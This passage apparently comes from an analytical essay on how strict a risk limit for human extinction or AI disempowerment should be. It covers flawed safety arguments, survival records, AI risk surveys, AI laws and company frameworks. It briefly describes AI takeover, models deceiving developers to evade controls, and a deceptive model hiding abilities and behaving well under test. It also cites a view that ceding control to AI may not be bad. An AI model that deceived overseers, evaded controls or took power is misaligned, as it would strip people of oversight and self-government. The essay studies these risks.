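A limit with only one category also produces a cliff. An outcome that destroyed 95% of the future's value would count in full, while one that destroyed 40% might not count at all. We can avoid this by giving disempowerment a weight w, where extinction has a weight of 1. An activity then passes if

(extinction risk) + w × (disempowerment risk) ≤ limit for extinction.

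The table applies several illustrative weights to three extinction limits from earlier sections. The last column uses the AI system described above, with an extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year and a disempowerment risk of 1 in a million.

| Weight w | Limit on disempowerment alone, from Russell's 10⁻⁸ a year | From Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year | From Aaronson's 2%, taken once | The example system, compared with Russell's limit |
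|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2% | 100 times too high |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4% | 50 times too high |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 20% | 10 times too high |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹³ | no limit | 10% too high |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² | no limit | passes, at a fifth of the limit |

The example system passes only if the weight is 0.009 or less, so someone who thought that losing self-government was 1% as bad as extinction would reject it. Changing the weight by a factor of 1,000 moves the limit by the same factor, which is much smaller than the ten-million-fold gap between Russell's limit and Kent's. The weight matters most when the extinction limit is loose. Under Aaronson's 2% limit, even certain disempowerment would pass if the weight were below 0.02.

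One way to find a weight is to ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid living without any say in how society is run. If someone with 40 years left would give up four, the implied weight is 0.1. The answers would be hard to interpret because nobody has lived under a permanent machine government, and people who can't vote out their own rulers might answer differently from people who can.

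A single weight also doesn't show how much the possible outcomes differ. Suppose nine takeovers in ten would be comfortable, with a weight of 0.05, and one in ten would be so cruel that people thought it worse than extinction, with a weight of 1.5. The average weight is 0.195, and the rare cruel outcome accounts for more than three quarters of it. A regulator who estimated the weight by imagining a typical takeover would set the limit about four times too loose.

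If disempowerment is only a partial loss, large benefits can also outweigh it. Suppose an AI took permanent control but gave people the 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's simplest model. People with 40 years left would come out ahead unless each year under its rule was worth less than 3% of a year today. By that calculation, they should accept even a 100% chance of takeover.

### A limit that benefits cannot offset

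That result may look like a reason not to trade self-government off against longer lives at all. There is an old idea in political philosophy that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. On this view, a permanent takeover wrongs people however well the AI treats them, and extra years of life don't make up for it. HSE's upper limits are similar in that HSE doesn't normally relax them for a profitable activity.

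People routinely delegate decisions to judges, pilots and central banks, so delegation itself can't be the objection. But governments can dismiss a pilot or change a central bank's mandate. A permanent transfer of control removes that option and binds future generations who never agreed to it. John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. A similar argument suggests that even a unanimous vote could not make a permanent transfer acceptable.

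But the principle doesn't provide a numerical limit. Forbidding any chance of permanent disempowerment would set the limit at zero, which almost no activity could meet. A regulator would have to use other grounds to choose a ceiling, say 1 in 10,000 for a single decision, and then refuse to raise it for any benefit. The principle would still matter, because a company could no longer defend a 1% risk of takeover by promising to cure cancer.

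*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing over control is not necessarily bad. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says that refusing to let well-intentioned AI take over could be a "grave mistake". It compares human decision-making in such a future to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison supports temporary guardianship better than permanent rule, since children grow up and their parents' authority ends.

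The principle would be more difficult to defend if permanent AI rule were the only way to prevent most of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year. Holding to it would mean letting those people die, which many would find harder to accept than a machine government. A defender could question whether the medicine requires permanent AI rule, and it might not if AI is as obedient as the critics imagine.

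Like maximin, a strict prohibition gives no guidance when every option carries some of the risk. For example, blocking one AI system might let a dictatorship with a better one take over the world. The regulator would then have to compare probabilities again, even if it still excluded benefits such as wealth and long life from the comparison.

### Conditions in place of a probability

A regulator could instead list the abilities that people must keep and stop any activity that would remove one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegating authority to AI doesn't amount to disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, options for replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, so the list might contain these three conditions. The regulator could check whether each condition holds today without having to date the catastrophe or judge whether it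 is permanent. It would also find out about a failure while people could still repair it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They leave open what level of any of these would be dangerous.

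People can also keep a power on paper after they have lost it in practice. The British monarch can still legally refuse assent to a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708. An inspector who checked every year whether the legal power existed would have reported no change for three centuries. But monarchs also lost power suddenly. Parliament's side executed one king in 1649, and another fled in 1688, so a condition such as "the king commands the army" would have failed on a recognisable date.

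Regular drills would be a better test than reading the rules. Suppose that for one week every year, a government switched off the AI that ran its tax office, and staff coped each time. After 20 drills, this would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure was below about 14% per drill. Drills can reveal that people have lost an ability, but a few decades of them can't show that the risk is below a limit of 1 in 100 million.

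The power to shut down an AI system is useful only if people are willing to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki give human dependence as one reason an off switch may not be enough, along with systems being spread over many places and the difficulty of noticing that something is wrong. If a country's food deliveries stopped whenever its AI did, officials might have a working switch and never press it. The condition therefore must include the ability to live without the system for a stated time.

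A commenter in the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* says that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment. An AI is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown, so whoever controls it can still turn it off. But if competing companies control the AIs, each has a reason to leave its own running, and the transfer of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue even if every system were fully obedient. The conditions would have to cover the whole economy as well as each system, and it is unclear who would have the authority to enforce them.

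Conditions also involve an unstated tolerance for risk. American nuclear plants must shut down if an emergency generator stays out of service for longer than a fixed time, and somebody had to judge how long was safe enough. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. They warn that neither has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is already inadequate, because a margin may remain. Whoever sets the conditions would have to decide how much margin is enough.

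### What laws and company policies cover

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition doesn't require any deaths, so it is closer to a list of conditions than to a limit on deaths. Signatories write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so the code gives no common number. Because the definition concerns control of individual models, it would not clearly apply if people gradually handed the economy to thousands of models, each of which an operator could still shut down.

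California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. A model evading its developer's control is one of the listed causes, but the harm must still meet one of these thresholds. A sudden takeover in which an AI seized data centres would probably meet the $1 billion threshold without hurting anyone. A slow transfer of control through legal contracts would meet neither, because it would involve no such incident and no property damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, but only when the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of the same kind of harm.

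New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither version would cover a gradual loss of political influence.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under that definition, a society that lost control to AI but stayed prosperous might not count as severely harmed. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was closer to the European wording because it covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may use different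 terms.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. The scores cover only written policies, and a company may do more in practice than it promises.

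The wording matters more in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. If a company never defined an acceptable risk of losing control, it would be hard to show that it had exceeded one. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. On that measure, a company that handed a decision to AI because its rivals already had would add no risk, although Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control in this way.

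## Whether a very low limit can be shown to be met

A company that defined an acceptable risk would still have to show that its own risk was lower. Tests and expert opinion might show that a risk is below 1 in 10, but not that it is below Russell's 10⁻⁸ a year or Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. For that, the company would need an argument, as the collider physicists did. People who agree on how bad extinction would be still disagree about whether any argument can be trusted to show that a risk is so low.

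### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

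The report supplies P(X | A), which is 10⁻⁹. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. Anyone with no other information should be much less sure that the incumbent will win, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

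A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives can be at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

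These rates don't apply directly to a safety report. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, which rarely changes a conclusion, and physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers. But journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted. The closest comparison may be the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory and knew the stakes, but their model left out reactions in one ingredient, lithium-7.

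Long arguments have more places to go wrong. The supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The possibility of error would then add less than the claimed 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given an error, was below about 1 in 1.5 million. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument ignored that only survivors can make it.

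The table shows the risk that remains after an argument that would prove an activity completely safe if it were sound.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 10% chance of disaster if flawed | 1 in 1,000 if flawed | 1 in a million if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |

Four of the nine combinations reach 10⁻⁸, and none comes close to 10⁻¹⁵. If a flawed argument provides no evidence, an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can lower our estimate by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Someone who gave a technology a 1% chance of destroying the world before hearing the argument should still give it about a 1 in 100,000 chance afterwards. One argument therefore can't show that an activity meets a very low limit unless the activity already seemed very unlikely to be dangerous.

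### Objections to the formula

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. That is a fair objection when the estimate is moderate, but an estimate below one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues add that the correction hardly matters when the estimate is already high, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

Another worry is that the formula forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. One reply is that without a plausible mechanism, disaster seems just as likely if we don't drop it, so the two risks cancel out. The argument behind a risk estimate may also be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that we should take a report's figure of 10⁻⁹ at face value, and the risk is otherwise 10⁻⁶, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷, about 100 times the report's figure.

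The formula's main weakness is that it depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows. In their LHC example, if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. If society would accept only ten expected deaths, roughly what Kent guessed for RHIC, that chance would have to be below 1 in 65,000. They consider even the 0.15% bound a bold assumption without a substantial argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety.

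A physicist could answer that a mistake about white dwarfs is no reason to expect a black hole to swallow the Earth, so the true figure might be far below 0.15%. That seems right if the mistake is in the arithmetic, but less so if it is in the underlying theory, because an error there could affect every estimate at once.

Extremely small probabilities are the hardest to defend. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study of white dwarfs, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC. If the chance of a flaw in the argument behind that figure and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a trillion, the risk would still be 10⁻²⁴, or 10¹⁶ times his figure.

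Adding separate arguments helps more than calculating a smaller probability from a single argument. The white dwarf study combined three arguments, based on the evaporation of black holes, their electric charge and the age of white dwarfs. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. That chance could be much higher if they shared a mistaken assumption.

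### What a clean record can prove

A record of survival can be used to put an upper bound on the risk without a theory of how the disaster would happen. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of N years without a disaster is (1 − r)^N, which falls to about 5% when r is 3/N. So N years without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below about 3/N. The lift with 3,000 safe trips was an example of this rule, counted in trips instead of years.

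The world has had nuclear weapons for 81 years without a war that ended humanity, so the yearly risk of such a war is probably below 3.7%. It would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show that its risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year, and 300 million years to show that it was below 10⁻⁸. For 10⁻¹⁵, it would take about 200,000 times the age of the universe.

Regulators gather evidence about ordinary machines faster by counting many at once, since 440 reactors accumulate 440 reactor-years every year. An AI company could count conversations the same way. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would show that the risk was below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per conversation. But that bound would still allow three expected catastrophes in the next billion conversations. A clean record can't rule out a disaster over an equal amount of future use, whatever unit we count in. The next system may also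 be more capable, which would make the old record only partly relevant.

Smaller accidents can provide a partial check. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters, people can compare those predictions with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, put it at 70%.

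Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the forecast 62% is about 4% a year, or about 200 times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. HSE's limit applies to one industrial site, though, while the forecast covers every use of AI worldwide and includes financial damage. People will be able to check the forecast by 2050. But even an accurate forecast of accidents that kill 50 people might be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction, if extinction would happen in a different way.

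### Nobody left to record a failure

Only survivors can examine the record of past catastrophes. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Suppose huge asteroids hit 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets, and intelligent life later exists on all 500 planets that escaped but on only 50 of those that were hit. Scientists on 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would find a crater on their own planet, although the true rate was 50%. If no planet recovered from an impact, no scientists would find a crater, however common impacts were.

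The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the anthropic shadow doesn't bias estimates in this way. A familiar example supports him. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him has good reason to think they missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed his own death. Our survival likewise seems to be evidence that the dangers were small. The comparison holds only if we may treat our own existence as something that could have failed to happen, and philosophers disagree about that.

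The dispute matters less for very low limits. Even if we take humanity's 200,000 years of survival at face value, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 a year, and only for natural risks. Correcting for survivorship could weaken that bound but not bring it near 10⁻⁸.

### How far apart the estimates for AI are

AI has no long record and no accepted theory of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, so most estimates come from asking people. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to quantify existential hazards in 2020. They found no single best method, but they did find that people who work on existential risk often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones are available.

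The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About a tenth of the 19,874 invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

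Two other studies used nearly the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked it of 241 language models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked it of a Harvard audience before and after Nate Soares presented his book there. Its version of the question added the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded.

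| Source | Who answered | Probability of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 members of the audience, 2026 | Median 50% before the event, 70% after |
| Kauk | 241 language models, 2026 | Median 10%; middle 90% of answers from 3.5% to 15.8% |

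The models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do, but this is poor evidence that 10% is right. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written.

Individual estimates differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two people who have worked at leading AI companies, Geoffrey Irving, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel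 Prize for work on neural networks, said that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their responses to statements about AI fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other as an agent that might resist. Among those who had a good knowledge of research on supervising highly capable AI, 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some of the scepticism about AI's dangers comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read it. His sample included only about ten safety researchers,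 mostly from one fellowship programme.

Arguments seem to change newcomers' views more than specialists'. Reading a short passage about AI safety barely changed the views of Field's experts. At Harvard, a third of the audience raised their estimates after about an hour of talk and discussion, but none of the ten self-described experts did. The audience was hardly typical, since they had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

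Critics also question the surveys themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its question about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, because someone can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something else day to day.

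AI Impacts' general question sets no time limit, so we can't compare the answers directly with a yearly limit. If the whole 10% fell within the next century, it would be about 1 in 950 a year, 100,000 times Russell's looser limit of 10⁻⁸. An answer of 0.1% would still be 1,000 times the limit. The surveys are therefore more useful for judging a very strict limit than a loose one, because researchers are split over whether the risk from AI exceeds the 2% Scott Aaronson would accept, but nearly every positive answer implies a risk above 10⁻⁸ a year. Nobody can show that AI meets such a limit, and most of the people asked seem to think it doesn't.

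### Risk levels in words

AI companies mostly describe the risks of their systems in words rather than numbers. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10 million, and neither figure would meet Russell's limit.

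Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade doesn't contradict his employer's report. His estimate covers AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet, while the report covers one model. Each successive model could have a very low risk, by the company's wording, while the total risk grew to 10%.

Limits stated in words also make it hard to see when a company lowers its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They recommend stating the highest acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, so that outsiders would notice if it changed.

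Some companies also support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments: the model can't do serious harm, the controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong together one time in a million. But a deceptive model could defeat all three by hiding its abilities, getting round the controls and behaving well under test. If there were a 1 in 100 chance of such a model, the three arguments together would be no more reliable than one.

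### Using a limit that nobody can verify

A strict regulator could keep the very low limit and forbid anything that can't be shown to meet it. Kent's rule about bounds and Russell's demand that developers prove their systems safe both lead toward this approach. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a similar principle, under which a bigger possible disaster justifies precautions at a lower probability. It points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large set of trials to rely on either. The obvious objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything. The reply is that this doesn't matter for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

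That reply works as long as the estimates stay high. Suppose better research brought the estimate for AI down to one in a million. That would still be 100 times a limit of 10⁻⁸, and the chance of a flawed argument might prevent further research from lowering the estimate enough to meet the limit. The limit would then amount to a permanent ban. But as with maximin, the ban might fail the same test, because it carries its own risks.

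Others would replace the numerical limit with qualitative ones, such as requiring a particular safeguard once a model can do a particular dangerous task. An inspector can test both the ability and the safeguard. But like the conditions for keeping human control, these limits involve an unstated tolerance for risk. Stelling and colleagues want developers to justify each pairing of ability and safeguard with a risk model showing that the remaining risk is below a stated tolerance.

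A third possibility is to keep the number as a design target, even though nobody can verify it directly. Aviation does something like this. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers can instead use two independent systems that each fail about once in 100,000 hours, so both would fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. The maker can check each system with 300,000 hours of testing, or about four months with a hundred units running.

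The calculation depends on the two systems being independent. If one failure in a hundred disabled both at once, both would fail together once in ten million hours, 100 times too often. Nobody has yet divided an AI system's risk of catastrophe into parts that engineers can test separately, so a target of 10⁻⁸ gives AI developers much less guidance than it would give an aircraft maker.

A target can also reward overconfidence. If one company claims a risk of 10⁻⁹ and another admits that its argument could be wrong and reports 10⁻⁶, the second looks a thousand times more dangerous. A regulator could reduce this by requiring every company to include in its figure the chance that its argument is flawed, and to let independent teams repeat the calculation. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and think such methods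 could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. But even if they cut it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, meeting Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ would still require the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed to be below 1 in a billion.

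## One case under every criterion, and the premises that divide them

Suppose a research facility has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone, a best estimate that already allows for mistakes in the safety argument. The facility runs indefinitely, can't cause a smaller accident, and produces benefits worth $20 billion a year to people now alive. With 8.2 billion people alive, the risk is 820 expected deaths a year. The table compares this risk with the yearly limits from earlier sections, starting with the loosest.

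| Criterion | Yearly limit on extinction | The facility, at 10⁻⁷ a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | passes, 2,000 times below |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" individual risk | 10⁻⁶ | passes, 10 times below |
| Even chance of surviving a million years | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | passes, 7 times below |
| Benefits to the living, at Jones's $10 million a life | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | passes, at about 40% of the limit |
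| Russell's looser figure | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times too high |
| Russell's stricter figure | 10⁻⁹ | 100 times too high |
| Even chance of surviving a billion years | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 140 times too high |
| One expected death a year among the living | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 820 times too high |
| HSE's line extended to everyone | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | about 80,000 times too high |
| Kent, people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁸ times too high |
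| One expected life a year, with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁹ times too high |
| Tonn, if the figure is yearly | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹³ times too high |
| Kent, with future generations | 10⁻²² | 10¹⁵ times too high |
| Dutch line extended to everyone | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 7 × 10¹⁵ times too high |
| Maximin | 0 | fails at any risk |

Bostrom's life-expectancy test has no fixed yearly limit. The average person has about 40 years left, so each year of operation shortens their expected life by 40 × 10⁻⁷ years, or about two minutes. The facility passes if a year of its work lengthens the average life by more than that.

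If the facility were the only threat to humanity, we would have a 50% chance of surviving about 7 million years. That is more than four times as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, but less than 1% of the time the Earth should stay habitable.

Whether the facility meets a limit on a single decision depends on how long it runs. Its cumulative risk would reach Compton's limit of three in a million after 30 years, and Aaronson's 2% after about 200,000 years.

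The three strictest limits above zero lie within a factor of 700 of each other, but they don't support one another. The Dutch rule gives extra weight to large accidents and counts no future lives, while Kent's lower figure includes future lives without that extra weight. Someone who accepted both premises would apply the Dutch rule to Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives and get a limit of 10⁻³⁷.

### How far each premise moves the limit

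We can rank the premises by changing one at a time and keeping the others fixed. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Premise | What changes | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives in space count | 8.2 billion lives become 10³² or 10⁵² | 22 to 42 |
| The limit tightens with the number killed | HSE's point for 50 deaths, extended with a slope of −1 instead of 0 | 8 |
| Many deaths at once count for more than their sum | The slope becomes −2 instead of −1 | 8 more |
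| Benefits to the living count | One tolerable death a year becomes the break-even point | 3 for the facility, 10 for a superintelligence that adds 1,400 years to each life |
| Future lives on Earth count | 8.2 billion lives become 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 4 to 7 |
| Nuclear waste is the benchmark, not chemical works | 0.01 tolerable deaths a year become 0.000005 | 3 |
| The limit is for one decision, not one year | The risk lasts 10 years, a century or a billion years | 1, 2 or 9 |
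| Waiting and risk aversion count | The worked example of the irreversible technology | less than 1 |

The premises interact, so their ranking would change with the activity. For example, the number of future lives no longer matters for a technology that improves life for every later generation.

Premises that move the limit equally far can differ in how well they are supported. Extra aversion to many deaths at once moves it by eight orders of magnitude, but the usual justification, public shock, doesn't carry over to extinction. Tightening the limit in proportion to the number killed has an equally large effect and is much harder to reject. Without it, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone would be no worse than the same chance of killing one village. Some contractualists accept something close to that.

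Benefits justify a much looser limit only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1 or below, or if the health gains are very large. With γ above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk however much AI speeds up growth. Growiec and Prettner find this in *The Economics of p(doom)* for a danger that rises with output.

These premises can account for the whole gap between Bostrom's 97% and Tonn's 10⁻²⁰. Ignoring the benefits and allowing one expected death lowers the limit by 9.9 orders of magnitude. Counting Sagan's 500 trillion future people lowers it by another 4.8. Using Kent's benchmark from nuclear waste, which allows five millionths of a death instead of one, lowers it by the remaining 5.3. This accounting relies on an illustrative reading of Tonn's duty of fairness, and it compares a one-time limit with what may be a yearly one.

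### Is extinction worse than the deaths in it?

One reason to judge extinction worse than the sum of its deaths is the loss of future lives. Growiec and Prettner also mention the loss of human history and heritage, and say it is intuitive that extinction is the greater loss. Psychologists have tested whether the public shares this intuition.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who care mainly about the immediate deaths should choose the first difference. The researchers counted anyone who chose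 the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers ran the experiment on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, and randomly assigned each person to one version of the question. One version made the victims zebras, which the researchers expected would draw less attention to the victims' suffering. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. A fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way".

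| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The last column comes from 71 people recruited through effective altruism and existential risk groups. In the other samples, every prompt raised the share significantly except the sterility prompt in the US sample, where the difference fell just short of significance.

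The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes in another order, including anyone who thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth to survive. If we count those people as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British share falls from 23% to 19% without a prompt, and from 77% to 67% with the excellent future.

The reminder may also have steered people towards the answer the researchers expected, though half the British participants and 60% of the Americans still didn't give it. Schubert and colleagues think the unprompted answers partly reflect a failure to consider long-term consequences, and found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But nobody knows whether the future would be excellent, as it was described to participants, so the 77% shows what people would think if they were sure it would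 be.

The experiment gives little guidance on how strict a limit should be. If only deaths count, extinction is 1.25 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Someone who finds the gap between that catastrophe and extinction greater than the gap between no catastrophe and that one must think extinction is more than twice as bad, which tightens a limit based on deaths by a factor of at least 1.6. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would tighten it by a factor of more than a million. A person could give the "uniquely bad" answer and accept either factor.

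Another of their surveys, of 183 Americans, addressed the impersonal view more directly. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average was 4.45, just above the midpoint of 4. People who leaned towards yes were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad, as were those who expected the future to be good.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five further studies in the United States and China. In three of them, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. In the earlier survey of 183 Americans, 78% had said extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty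 to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. These results support the claim that most people think extinction is bad, and for reasons beyond the deaths. However, the main studies don't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100% of people dying, and Caviola worked on both papers, so they are not an independent test of it.

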